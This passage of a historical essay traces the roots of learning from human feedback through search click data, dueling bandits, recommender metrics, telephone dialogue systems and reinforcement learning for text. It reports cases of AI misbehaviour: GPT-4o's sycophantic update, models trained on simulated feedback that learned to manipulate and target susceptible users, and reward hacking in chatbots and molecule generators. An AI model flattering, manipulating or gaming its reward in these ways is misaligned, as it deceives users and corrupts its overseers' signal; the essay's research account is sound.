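About 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund used Joachims's experimental search engine, which combined results from five others. After 260 queries with clicks, he compared its learned ranking with Google's by interleaving. This method merges two rankings into one list so that, wherever users stop reading, they have seen almost the same number of links from the top of each. Users can't tell which ranking supplied a link. The learned ranking got more clicks on 29 queries and Google's on 13, while the other 46 queries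 were ties or had no clicks. The difference was significant, but the users were a small group with similar interests, and Joachims claimed an advantage only for that group.

Joachims, Granka and colleagues checked what clicks mean by tracking students' eyes as they searched with Google, in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005). The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked on the first far more. When separate judges thought the first result looked better, students clicked on it alone 19 times and on the second alone once. When the judges preferred the second, students still clicked on the first alone five times and on the second alone twice. The bias remained when the researchers secretly swapped the two results, so Google's placing the better result first could not fully explain it.

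Students also clicked on worse results when the researchers made the whole list worse by reversing it, so a click doesn't mean the same thing in every list. Comparisons inferred from clicks were much more reliable. They agreed with the judges' preferences 80.8 percent of the time, while the judges agreed with one another 89.5 percent of the time. Joachims and colleagues suggested that the almost unlimited supply of clicks might more than make up for the difference.

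Interleaving tells a company which of two rankings is better, but it may have dozens to test, and every user who sees a bad one has a worse search. Yue and Joachims, in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, and Yue, Broder and colleagues (2009), in *The K-Armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, turned this into a mathematical problem. In each round the learner picks two options and observes only which one wins. A common measure of its loss, or regret, is

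r = ½ [ (P(best beats i) − ½) + (P(best beats j) − ½) ]

where i and j are the two options. If the best ranking beats one of them 60 percent of the time and the other 70 percent, the round costs (0.1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.15. The cost is zero only when the learner compares the best ranking with itself, which teaches it nothing.

The Bradley-Terry formula makes this problem easier by giving each option a score, but real preferences may not fit it. Yue and Joachims (2011), in *Beat the Mean Bandit*, used interleaving to compare six ways of ranking results and designed their algorithm to allow for inconsistent preferences. In an example from *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Saha and colleagues, 2026), option A beats B 55 percent of the time and C 80 percent, while B beats C 95 percent. A is favored in both of its matchups, but B has the higher average win rate, 70 percent against 67.5. A learner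 that drops options with lower average win rates could therefore discard A, the best option.

Busa-Fekete's method of running policies against one another shows how close this work came to preference-based reinforcement learning. The main difference is that a search ranking is a single choice, so there is no credit assignment problem. By 2012, search researchers had a way to collect comparisons from ordinary users, a method for training a scorer on them, and a theory of which comparisons to collect next.

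### When clicks became the wrong goal

These methods find whatever gets the most clicks, and MSN's engineers checked that increasing clicks hadn't reduced the number of visits per user or the length of visits. Other companies found that more clicks didn't always mean more satisfied users.

YouTube's recommendations at first relied heavily on clicks and views. A misleading title or picture could get many clicks from people who then left, so in 2012 YouTube began to favor watch time. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, wrote in 2021 that views immediately fell 20 percent. YouTube accepted the loss because it thought the new measure was better for viewers.

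In their 2016 paper *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin described how YouTube's system predicted watch time. They trained a network to tell clicked videos from unclicked ones, but weighted each click by the minutes watched. The learned odds are then the total watch time divided by the number of times people saw the video and didn't click. Suppose YouTube shows two videos 100 times each. One gets 20 clicks from people who watch for half a minute, so its odds are 10 / 80 = 0.13. The other gets 5 clicks from people who watch for eight minutes, so its odds are 40 / 95 = 0.42. These odds are close to the actual averages of 0.10 and 0.40 minutes per showing, and the second video ranks higher despite having a quarter of the clicks.

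People regret some of the time they spend watching videos, so YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counted only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watch time". Few viewers answer such surveys, so the company trained a model to predict how the others would have answered. It checked the predictions against survey answers held out of the training data.

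In 2014 Facebook announced that it would show fewer clickbait headlines, after a survey in which people preferred more informative headlines 80 percent of the time. That summer it also started paying several hundred people in Knoxville, Tennessee, called the feed quality panel, to give detailed feedback on their news feeds. Will Oremus, who described the panel in Slate in January 2016, also reported that 5 percent of users did 85 percent of the hiding of posts. Some of them hid nearly everything they saw, including posts they had liked, apparently to mark posts as read. A model that treated every hidden post as unwanted would have been badly wrong about what these users wanted.

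In February 2016 Facebook said it was asking tens of thousands of people a day how much they wanted to see particular stories at the top of their feeds. From then on, its ranking would combine the predicted chances that someone would want to see a story there and that they would click on, like, share or comment on it.

### How close this was to a reward model

A survey model like YouTube's or Facebook's serves much the same purpose as a reward model, since it extends people's judgments of a small sample to far more cases. Facebook announced its version 16 months before the paper by Christiano and colleagues, and its motive was the ordinary commercial one of wanting people to like its product. This is some of the best evidence that models of human judgment would have become a training signal even without safety-motivated researchers.

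But the survey models did less than RLHF does. They predicted what a particular viewer would think, whereas InstructGPT's reward model predicted the choices of a small group of raters and applied them to everyone. Their predictions were also one of several signals, and engineers chose the weight of each. Most importantly, a recommender, like a search ranker, can only choose from what already exists.

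Usually such a system also ranked items by their predicted value, as TAMER did, without training a separate policy. That began to change in late 2018, when Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google described a YouTube recommender trained by policy gradients to choose among millions of videos. It used probability weights to correct for the choices of earlier systems, and its rewards came from users' behavior. Recommendation engineers had thus begun training policies on human feedback on their own, about a year and a half after Christiano and colleagues and before OpenAI's first paper applying such training to language models. They had no apparent reason to train a policy that writes text.

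### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

These problems recurred with chatbots. ChatGPT's users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, which gives OpenAI far more feedback than paid raters could. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, and OpenAI later said that it also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

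In a May 2 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It still considered this data useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the new reward signal.

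OpenAI's tests hadn't caught the problem. The new version did well on standard evaluations, and users seemed to like it in a live comparison. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. It promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a release in future, even when test results were good. In an earlier post, it had said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback", which is similar to what YouTube had concluded about clicks.

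In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues found experimental evidence of this danger by training language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users to get approval. When only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving normally with everyone else. Unlike a recommender, which could only choose manipulative content that someone else had made, these models wrote it themselves.

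Companies have nevertheless kept working on user feedback, usually as one signal among several. In May 2025 Eric Han and colleagues at Meta described a reward model that predicts whether a user will react to a chatbot's answer with a heart. Training the chatbot on this reward together with rewards for helpfulness and safety raised the number of hearts by 28 percent in a live test. The team also ran into reward hacking and had to balance the three rewards carefully. Their method has the same parts as InstructGPT's, but unpaid users replace the trained raters.

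Current research also applies dueling bandits to chatbots, treating the prompt as the context and two answers as the options. Learning quickly requires showing people answers of uncertain quality, and a user who keeps getting two bad ones may stop trusting the system. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) limits this risk with a running safety budget. Its algorithm shows two experimental options only when it can guarantee that the better option in each pair has been, in total, nearly as good as a trusted baseline. Otherwise it pairs the baseline with the most informative promising alternative. In simulations, the algorithm met the safety requirement in every round but learned somewhat more slowly than methods without it. The guarantee covers only how often a user would prefer an answer to the best one available, so it wouldn't protect users who prefer flattery.

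## Dialogue systems trained on user satisfaction

By the late 1990s, researchers were treating telephone conversations with automated systems as reinforcement learning problems and asking callers how satisfied they were. Unlike a recommender, which picks an item and gets a click or no click, a telephone system has to get through a whole conversation, where one misheard word can spoil the rest.

### A phone call as a reinforcement learning problem

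*A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert, 2000) argued that designing a dialogue is an optimization problem. In a system that finds restaurants, for example, the state is the system's estimate of what the caller wants, such as cheap Italian food in the south of the city, and its confidence in each part. The actions include asking for the price range, confirming the area and naming a restaurant. Most of the reward comes at the end, when the caller has the information or hangs up without it.

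A group at Cambridge University later used a reward of this kind, giving 20 points for a successful call and subtracting 1 for every turn. An eight-turn call earns 12 if it succeeds and −8 if it fails. If confirming the area adds one turn, it is worth doing only when it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. Whether it does depends on how often the speech recognizer makes mistakes and how callers react to them, so a designer's guess could be wrong.

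Dialogue systems that tracked several possible meanings of what a caller said typically needed about 100,000 dialogues to train. Collecting that many real calls was expensive, so researchers usually trained the systems on a simulated caller. A good simulator took a lot of work to build and still only roughly matched real people. Researchers also had to decide what counted as a good call.

### PARADISE, an early learned reward

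Researchers tested two dialogue systems that gave train times. The first confirmed each detail with a yes-or-no question. The second included its guess in the next question, so when it misrecognized "Turin" as "Merano", it asked a caller going to Milan what time they wanted to leave Merano. The first system succeeded more often, but its calls were about twice as long, and the researchers couldn't tell which difference mattered more.

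In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed letting callers' satisfaction settle the question. Their method scores a dialogue by

Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

Here κ measures task success, each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of turns, and α and wᵢ are weights. N converts a quantity to standard deviations above or below its average, so that turns and seconds are on the same scale. The success measure corrects for luck:

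κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is how often the details exchanged in the call match the ones the caller was supposed to exchange, and P(E) is how often they would match by chance. With 79.5 percent agreement and 7.9 percent expected by chance, κ is 0.716 / 0.921, or 0.78.

To find the weights, researchers survey callers after their calls and use linear regression to predict their satisfaction from success and costs. Walker and colleagues illustrated this with invented data for 16 callers. The regression dropped the length of the call, which added little once it knew the number of repairs (lines spent correcting misunderstandings), and gave

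Performance = 0.40 · N(κ) − 0.78 · N(repairs)

Suppose a caller completes the task, so κ = 1, with 10 lines of repair. In the invented data κ averages 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.35, and repairs average 18.5 with a standard deviation of 12.3. The caller is therefore 0.73 standard deviations above average on success and 0.69 below average on repairs, for a score of 0.40 × 0.73 + 0.78 × 0.69 = 0.83. Two other callers show the range:

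| κ | Lines of repair | Satisfaction (1 to 6) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.5 | 6 | 1.43 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 4 | 0.83 |
| 0.19 | 30 | 1 | −1.37 |

By this measure the quicker system did better, averaging 0.44 against −0.44, although it completed fewer of the tasks. The difference was not statistically significant.

After the regression, the formula could predict satisfaction without further surveys, which makes it an early learned reward. In 1998, 19 years before the paper by Christiano and colleagues, Walker and colleagues used such a reward to train a system for checking email by phone.

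The PARADISE formula used only a few totals that a researcher had chosen to count, whereas a modern reward model takes the text of an answer as input and learns what matters. Two calls with the same totals therefore got the same PARADISE score, even if one system had been rude. The formula also assumed that each total affects satisfaction independently, which later researchers questioned. Measuring κ requires knowing what the caller wanted, which is usually impossible unless the researchers assigned the task. Walker and colleagues pointed out that κ also gives no extra credit for suggesting an express train instead of a slow one.

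The framework was influential for years as a way to evaluate dialogue systems. But *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review of evaluation methods, found that it was used much less by then, because sophisticated chatbots are too complex for it to assess well.

### NJFun

Walker and Litman also worked on NJFun, a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey. It had to find out what activity the caller wanted, where, and at what time of day. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) used NJFun to test whether a policy learned from real calls would work better.

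The researchers set in advance every decision with an obvious answer and left two kinds for the system to learn. It had to learn whether to ask an open question ("How may I help you?") or a restrictive one that told the caller what to say, and whether to confirm what the caller had said. Seven facts about the call, including the recognizer's confidence and whether there had been trouble earlier, defined 62 states. The system had two options in 42 of them, which makes 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies.

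Training took place in three stages:

1. Fifty-four AT&T employees made 311 calls to carry out assigned tasks, such as finding a winery near Lambertville that was open in the morning. Wherever the system had a choice, it chose at random.
2. From the logs, the researchers counted how often each action in each state led to each next state. A call earned +1 if the system looked up exactly the right activity, place and time, and −1 otherwise.
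3. They used these counts to compute the best action in every state.

The learned policy opened with a general question and used a more restrictive one if it had to ask again. It mostly confirmed details that the recognizer had identified with low confidence, but the confidence level at which it stopped confirming was different for the activity, the place and the time.

Another 21 employees then made 124 calls to the new version. The share of calls in which the system ran exactly the right search rose from 52 to 64 percent, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.059). A measure that gave credit for partly correct searches improved significantly. The gain came after callers' first two tasks, where the success rate rose from 46 to 69 percent. On the first two tasks it fell from 66 to 55 percent, though that drop could have been chance.

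The comparison was with random choices, which are easy to beat, so Singh and colleagues also estimated how five standard strategies would have done, using the training calls that happened to follow each one. The learned policy had the highest estimated reward, but each estimate came from only 5 to 15 calls, and its lead over the best of the five was not significant.

Training did not significantly change any measure of caller satisfaction. After each call, callers said whether it had been good, so-so or bad, and filled in a survey about how easy the system was to use and whether they would use it again. Task completion was the only reward used in training, and only task completion and closely related measures improved.

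### Callers who said a failed call had succeeded

A deployed system isn't given the caller's goal, so it can't check whether it completed the task, but it can ask the caller. *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues, 2011) describes a Cambridge restaurant and pub guide trained directly on callers' answers, starting from a random policy and without a simulator.

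They could do so because their algorithm needed far fewer calls. It used a Gaussian process, which Brochu's group had used to model an artist's taste, to estimate the value of each action and the uncertainty of that estimate. For each decision, it drew one plausible value for every action and took the action with the highest draw. It therefore tried promising but uncertain actions and rarely chose clearly bad ones, so callers heard fewer nonsensical responses than they would have with random exploration.

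Over 24 days, 252 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk made 2,960 calls to the dialogue system. Callers were assigned a task for each call, and at the end they pressed 1 if they thought they had succeeded and 0 if not. After 680 calls, the system's policy performed about as well as one trained on a simulator.

Then the callers' answers and the logs began to disagree. Since the researchers had assigned the tasks, they could check which calls had really delivered everything asked for:

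| Policy | Tasks fully completed | Calls rated successful | Incomplete calls rated successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18% | 36% | 26% |
| Learning from callers | 54% | 77% | 57% |
| Trained on a simulator | 64% | 86% | 68% |

Callers rated incomplete calls as successful more often when the policy was better. Gašić and colleagues suggested that failure is obvious when a system behaves irrationally, but that callers find it hard to spot when the system seems sensible, and then tend to assume the call succeeded. With the policy that learned from callers, about a third of the "successful" ratings came from incomplete calls. Some of these calls were incomplete because callers forgot to ask for everything on their list.

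Wrong ratings seriously harm a dialogue system trained on them. In simulation, giving the system the wrong reward 30 percent of the time hurt its performance much more than errors in up to half of its speech input. The team also trained one policy on 1,952 recorded calls and another on only the 1,362 where the rating matched the log, and concluded that accurate rewards were crucial.

This is an early measurement of a problem RLHF still has. Raters catch fewer mistakes as a system's answers become more plausible, so improving the system can make its training signal worse.

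In 2013 Gašić, Breslin and colleagues dealt with the problem by training only on calls where the caller's rating matched the log (*On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction*). This works in an experiment, but it again requires knowing the caller's task.

### Turning ratings of conversations into preferences

In 2010, Meguro, Higashinaka and colleagues at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT were developing a "listening agent" for conversations with no task to complete. It was meant to make people feel that someone was paying attention to them. The team collected typed conversations between people, had others rate the conversations, and trained a policy with those ratings as part of the reward.

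*Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control* (Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami, 2012) used the order of users' ratings rather than their numerical values. A 6 on a seven-point scale is better than a 3, but not necessarily twice as good, and people use the scale differently. Standard inverse reinforcement learning treats every example as equally good, so it has to discard the mediocre ones, whereas this method kept all the conversations. Sugiyama's doctoral thesis, *Building Open-domain Conversational Agent by Statistical Learning with Various Large-scale Corpora* (2016), gives the details.

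The data were 1,259 conversations between 10 listeners and 37 speakers. Two other people rated each one from 1 to 7 according to how well heard they would have felt as the speaker. The researchers reduced every sentence to one of 32 types, such as a greeting, a question about habits or an expression of sympathy. The speaker's latest type was the state, and the listener's next type was the action. The algorithm then worked as follows:

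1. Start with some reward for each possible change in what the speaker is doing, for example from greeting to talking about an experience.
2. Use these rewards to estimate the value Q(s, a) of each listener action, looking two exchanges ahead.
3. Score each conversation by adding up the values of the listener's actions in it.
4. Find pairs of conversations that the scores put in the wrong order, and adjust the rewards to correct them.
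5. Repeat until the scores stop improving.

A program turned ratings of conversations into pairs, as Microsoft's had done for web pages in RankNet, without anyone comparing the conversations side by side. It produced almost 150,000 pairs from 700 rated conversations.

Sugiyama and colleagues trained the method on one person's ratings and tested it on the other's. Its scores had a correlation of 0.20 with those ratings, close to the 0.21 between the two people's own ratings. Using the ratings directly as rewards gave 0.07, and inverse reinforcement learning on the highly rated conversations gave about 0. When the researchers kept only conversations that the two people had rated similarly, the method reached 0.36, far below the raters' agreement of 0.82. The method therefore missed much of what people could see in clear cases, perhaps because it had only the sentence types and not the words.

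By 2012, a telecommunications company's researchers had learned a reward for dialogue from human preferences. Christiano and colleagues cited their paper among earlier work on learning from ratings and rankings. But the researchers tested only how well the learned reward ranked recorded conversations. Nobody talked to an agent that used it, and such an agent would have chosen an action such as "question about habits", while another program would have written the question itself.

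### Asking only when unsure

The Cambridge group went back to callers' own ratings and tried to use fewer of them. In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) trained a reward model and a policy at the same time, from live calls to a restaurant guide.

The reward model had to judge calls of different lengths, so a neural network first compressed each call into 64 numbers. It read 74 measurements per turn, including what the caller had probably meant and what the system had done, and learned to reconstruct them from a compressed version. This used 8,565 earlier calls and no ratings. A Gaussian process then learned to predict from the 64 numbers whether the caller would say they had found everything they wanted:

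P(success) = Φ( μ / √(1 + s²) )

Here μ is the model's best guess, on a scale where positive values mean success, s is its uncertainty, and Φ is the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If the probability was above 85 percent or below 15 percent, the system trusted the prediction. Otherwise it asked the caller. (For the first 50 calls the limits were wider, so that it asked more often.)

Suppose μ = 1.5 for two calls. If the first resembles many calls that people have rated, s might be 0.5, and the probability of success is Φ(1.34), or 91 percent, so the system doesn't ask the caller for a rating. If the second is unusual and s is 2, the probability is Φ(0.67), or 75 percent, so the system asks. The caller's answer is added to the reward model's data. That answer, or the model's prediction if the system didn't ask, determines whether the policy gets its 20 points. The model also allows for wrong answers,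 so a careless caller doesn't change its predictions much.

Su and colleagues trained three policies this way, with 850 calls each. Out of 2,550 calls the system asked for a rating in 454, about 150 per policy, and so avoided 82 percent of the requests. They compared the results with three other ways of getting the reward:

| Source of the reward | Rated successful, calls 400–500 | Rated successful, calls 500–850 |
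|---|---|---|
| Reward model that asks when unsure | 91.7% | 90.9% |
| Every caller's rating | 90.7% | 87.1% |
| Network trained on simulated calls | 89.0% | not tested |
| Only calls where the rating and log agree | 85.0% | not tested |

The first two methods differed significantly in the later calls. Using fewer ratings produced a better policy than using all of them, presumably because the reward model smoothed out callers' mistakes.

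The model was much better at recognizing success than failure. Among the calls it classified without requesting the caller's rating, callers considered 204 to be failures. The model classified 52 percent of these correctly and rewarded the rest as successes. Its training data contained few failures because the policy was already good. The test also measured success by callers' ratings, which Gašić's group had found too generous, so it doesn't show how many callers got everything they had been told to ask for.

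Several parts of this system reappeared a year later in Christiano and colleagues' work, including a reward model trained alongside the policy and the use of uncertainty to choose which questions to ask. Su and colleagues had read some of the same sources, including Brochu's work, the first German paper on preference-based reinforcement learning and *Active Reward Learning*. They agreed that people are better at comparing than at scoring, but thought that asking users to rank pairs of dialogues would cost too much in a real application. They said they wanted deployed systems to learn without a simulator or a large annotated collection of calls, and they did not mention the dangers of advanced AI. Su, Gašić and Young (2018) extended the work in a journal article that covered both online training and reward models prepared in advance.

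The system was small, covering about 150 venues, choosing among 20 actions and producing its sentences from templates. Su and colleagues acknowledged that rewarding task success alone might be too simple for many commercial products.

### Conversation without a task

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016), Jiwei Li and colleagues at Stanford, Microsoft and Ohio State trained a neural network that wrote its own replies. Networks trained to predict the next line of film subtitles often replied "I don't know", which fits almost anything. The researchers had two copies of the network talk to each other and trained them by policy gradients on a handwritten reward. It penalized repetition and replies likely to provoke a dull answer, and favored replies that fitted the conversation so far. People comparing whole simulated conversations preferred those from the trained network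 72 percent of the time and those from a strong network without this training 12 percent of the time. The method trained a policy to generate text but had no learned model of human judgment, so it could optimize only the qualities the researchers had specified in the reward.

The same year, Jiwei Li and a group at Facebook published *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop*, in which a program learned from people's reactions to its answers. It answered questions about films by choosing from a list of candidates rather than writing its own answers. It then received a written comment, a reward if the answer was correct, or both. One method trained the program to predict the person's comment, so it could learn from comments even without rewards.

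MILABOT came closer to combining the parts. Iulian Serban and colleagues in Montreal built it for the 2017 Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for bots that could chat with users of its voice assistant, and described it in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot*. It had 22 separate programs for proposing replies, some scripted, some retrieving existing text and some generating new text. Crowd workers gave about 200,000 grades from 1 to 5 to candidate replies, and a neural network learned to predict the grades. The team then tried several policies for choosing a reply:

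- One took the reply with the highest predicted grade.
- Another started from that policy and improved it by policy gradients, using the scores that Alexa users gave whole conversations.
- A third used Q-learning in a simulated conversation, with the predicted grades as the reward.
- Two more replaced or supplemented these signals with a model that predicted users' scores.

In the first live test, Alexa users gave the Q-learning version an average of 3.15 out of 5. The version that chose the response with the highest predicted grade averaged 2.80, slightly below the 2.86 of a simple system that combined two of the scripted programs. In a second test, however, the policy-gradient version scored 3.06 and Q-learning 2.92. These differences were small and changed between tests, so they are weak evidence for any one method. But MILABOT had a reward model trained on paid raters' judgments of text,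 and a policy trained against it, at about the time Christiano and colleagues were doing the same for robots and games.

Microsoft designed XiaoIce, a chatbot launched in China in 2014, to keep people talking. It measured success by the average number of turns in a conversation, which it reported as 23. Each extra turn raised XiaoIce's score, whereas the Cambridge guide lost a point for every turn. Long conversations may mean that people enjoy XiaoIce's company, but the measure has the same weakness as watch time.

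### Why these systems stayed narrow

The rewards were often more advanced than the policies they trained. NJFun chose between two options at each decision, the Cambridge guide chose among 20, and Sugiyama's agent chose among 32 types of sentence. With so few actions, the systems could learn from a few hundred conversations. People had written or approved the sentences in the telephone systems, so even a bad policy produced readable English. But feedback couldn't teach these systems a sentence that wasn't in their templates. Similarly, MILABOT's policies could only choose among replies that its 22 programs proposed.

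A language model has far more choices. If it picks from 50,000 pieces of text at every step, a reply of 20 pieces has about 10⁹⁴ possible forms, nearly all of them gibberish. Learning to write from only a rating at the end would be hopeless. Reinforcement learning becomes practical when the model already writes well and the feedback only has to make good replies more likely.

Text generators in 2016 were not good at open conversation. According to Sugiyama's thesis, bots with handwritten rules had repeatedly won the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition. Programs that retrieved replies from Twitter often produced something irrelevant or repeated what the user had said, and in one comparison users preferred the repetition. Sugiyama's own generator joined a phrase from the user's message to a related phrase from a large collection of text. If a user said they wanted to go to Tokyo, it might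 ask whether they were going to visit Tokyo Tower. Neural networks could produce typical replies but were harder to control.

As text generators improved, dialogue researchers began to apply human feedback to the text itself. In 2019 Natasha Jaques and colleagues trained chat models on signals in users' messages. Google's later chatbot LaMDA used models trained on raters' labels to choose among a large language model's replies.

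## Text generation: from automatic metrics to human ratings

In 2016, neural networks could already write passable translations and headlines, but open conversation was still too hard for them. Translations and headlines were easier because the source text determines most of what the output should contain. The networks generated every word themselves, so feedback could in principle train them to produce any sentence. Researchers began to train them with reinforcement learning in 2015, at first on automatic metrics and only later on people's ratings.

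### From single words to whole sentences

A translation network normally learns to predict each word of a human translation from the source sentence and the words before it. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) described two problems with this in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. The first, which they called exposure bias, is that the network is always given the correct previous words during training but has to use its own when it generates text, so an early mistake puts it in a situation it wasn't trained on. The second is that training scores one word at a time, while researchers judge the finished text.

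An earlier remedy for exposure bias sometimes gave the network its own words as input but still trained it to predict the next word of the human text. If the human text is "I took a long walk" and the network has written "I took a walk", this method trains it to write "walk" again.

Researchers usually scored finished text with an automatic metric. BLEU, the standard metric for translation, measures how many of the output's words and short phrases also appear in a human reference translation, and penalizes outputs that are too short. ROUGE-2, often used for summaries, measures the share of adjacent word pairs in the reference text that also appear in the output.

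Suppose the reference is "the minister denied the report on Sunday", which has six pairs of adjacent words. "The minister confirmed the report on Sunday" contains four of them and scores 0.67, although it states the opposite. "On Sunday the minister rejected the story" is correct but contains only two of them and scores 0.33.

Like NDCG in search, such a metric stays flat and then jumps as the network's weights change, so ordinary training can't optimize it directly. A policy gradient needs only a score for the finished text. Ranzato's group at Facebook therefore treated each word as an action and the BLEU or ROUGE score of the whole text as the reward. Their method, MIXER, has three steps:

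1. Train the network to predict the next word in the usual way.
2. Continue this training on all but the last two or three words of each text. Let the network write those words itself, score the result, and train those choices by policy gradients.
3. Let the network write a few more words of each text, and repeat until it writes the whole text.

The first step is essential because an untrained network chooses almost at random among about 10,000 words, whereas a trained one is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50. Ranzato and colleagues never got reinforcement learning to work from a randomly initialized network.

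MIXER raised ROUGE-2 from 13.0 to 16.2 for headlines, and BLEU from 17.7 to 20.7 for translations from German and from 27.8 to 29.2 for image captions. But the gains were partly specific to the metric. A headline model trained on ROUGE scored 5.8 on BLEU, while a network trained without reinforcement learning scored 8.2. The experiments measured quality only by automatic metrics, so they couldn't show whether readers would have noticed an improvement.

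### Google's translation raters

A year later, Wu, Schuster and colleagues at Google tested this in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). They trained a large network on 36 million pairs of English and French sentences, then refined it with reinforcement learning.

BLEU works poorly on single sentences, so they used a variant, GLEU, as the reward. GLEU counts the phrases of one to four words that the output shares with the reference. It divides that count by the total number of one- to four-word phrases in the output, and separately by the total in the reference, then takes the lower result. In the example above, the false sentence about the minister gets 13 / 22 = 0.59 and the correct one 7 / 22 = 0.32. For each source sentence, the program sampled 15 translations and used their average score as the baseline. It also kept a small amount of next-word training to stabilize learning.

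The refinement took about three days, after six days of ordinary training on 96 graphics processors. It raised the average BLEU score of a single network from 38.95 to 39.92 for English to French, but lowered it slightly, from 24.67 to 24.60, for English to German. The team then combined eight English-French networks and had people fluent in both languages score 500 translations from each system, from 0 for nonsense to 6 for perfect:

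| English to French | BLEU | Average rater score |
|---|---|---|
| Best older, phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | not given | 4.82 |

Reinforcement learning had improved the BLEU score without changing the raters' opinion. Wu and colleagues offered three possible reasons: 500 sentences may have been too few, the BLEU gain may have been too small for people to notice, or BLEU may not match what people value. The experiment can't show which of these explanations are right. The raters could detect a larger improvement, since they clearly preferred the neural system to the phrase-based one.

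The team's next experiments used Google's much larger production data and left out reinforcement learning. For each of six language pairs, raters scored three versions of 500 sentences, or 9,000 translations in all. By their ratings, the neural system closed more than half of the gap between the old system and human translators on every pair.

By September 2016, a single Google team had a network that wrote text, a policy-gradient method for training it, paid raters, and evidence that its automatic reward might be the wrong one. It used the raters' scores only to evaluate the system. There were practical reasons to hesitate before training on them. Wu and colleagues noticed that raters didn't always fully understand the sentences, and even human translations averaged only about 5 out of 6. A reward model trained on such scores would have had to detect small differences between translations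 that were already good.

### Keeping the tuned model near the original

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, dealt with unreliable rewards in another way. They started with a network trained on 30,000 songs to write melodies. Its melodies wandered, and 63 percent of its notes were part of excessive repetitions of a single note. The group wrote a reward based on rules from a composition textbook, such as staying in key and repeating short motifs, but knew these rules didn't fully describe good music. They therefore kept a fixed copy of the original network and penalized the new one for moving away from it.

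With π for the policy in training and π₀ for the original, the goal is to maximize

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π, π₀), where KL(π, π₀) = E[ log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

and both averages are over outputs y that the new policy produces. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two policies are identical and grows as they separate. (Jaques and colleagues divided the reward by a constant instead of multiplying the penalty, which has the same effect.)

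Suppose the original network produces one of three melodies: a single repeated note (probability 80 percent, reward 0), a pleasant tune (19 percent, reward 1), or noise that happens to satisfy the rules (1 percent, reward 2). With β = 1, a policy that always plays the noise has a reward of 2 and a KL penalty of log(1 / 0.01) = 4.61, so its total is −2.61. The original policy has an average reward of 0.21 and no penalty. The best policy multiplies each original probability by exp(r / β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. This gives an average reward of 0.48, a KL of 0.15 and a total of 0.33.

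| Penalty weight β | Repeated note | Pleasant tune | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 1 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 51% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 25% | 73% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The network stays close to its original behavior under a heavy penalty, but can exploit the faulty reward under a light one. In this example, the pleasant tune is most common at an intermediate penalty. The formula also prevents the tuned network from producing anything to which the original gave zero probability.

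In the real experiment, excessive repetition fell to almost nothing. A network trained on the rules without the penalty drifted so far from the original network that the original would have given its notes about the same probability as random ones. In 192 ratings on Amazon Mechanical Turk, people compared pairs of melodies and significantly preferred those from all three versions of the method to those from the original network. The ratings played no part in training. The listeners didn't hear melodies from the network trained without the penalty, so their preference doesn't show that the penalty improved the music.

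Even with the penalty, the network could still exploit a bad reward. In a second experiment, on generating drug-like molecules, it learned to score well by writing "N" over and over or producing long chains of carbon, and the researchers had to add rules against both. The finished version wrote valid molecules 36 percent of the time, up from 30 percent, but its molecules tended to be simpler and scored worse on one measure of resemblance to drugs.

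Jaques and colleagues, who worked on melodies and molecules without a learned reward, took the idea for the penalty from KL control, a branch of control theory. They used it because they did not completely trust either the data or a handwritten reward. OpenAI later adopted the penalty for language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues credited Jaques's work for it. They wrote that it keeps the outputs varied, keeps them within the range where the reward model is valid, and keeps the text coherent when raters are judging only its style. InstructGPT's training used the same formula, and the penalty became a standard safeguard in RLHF.

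### Translation as a bandit problem

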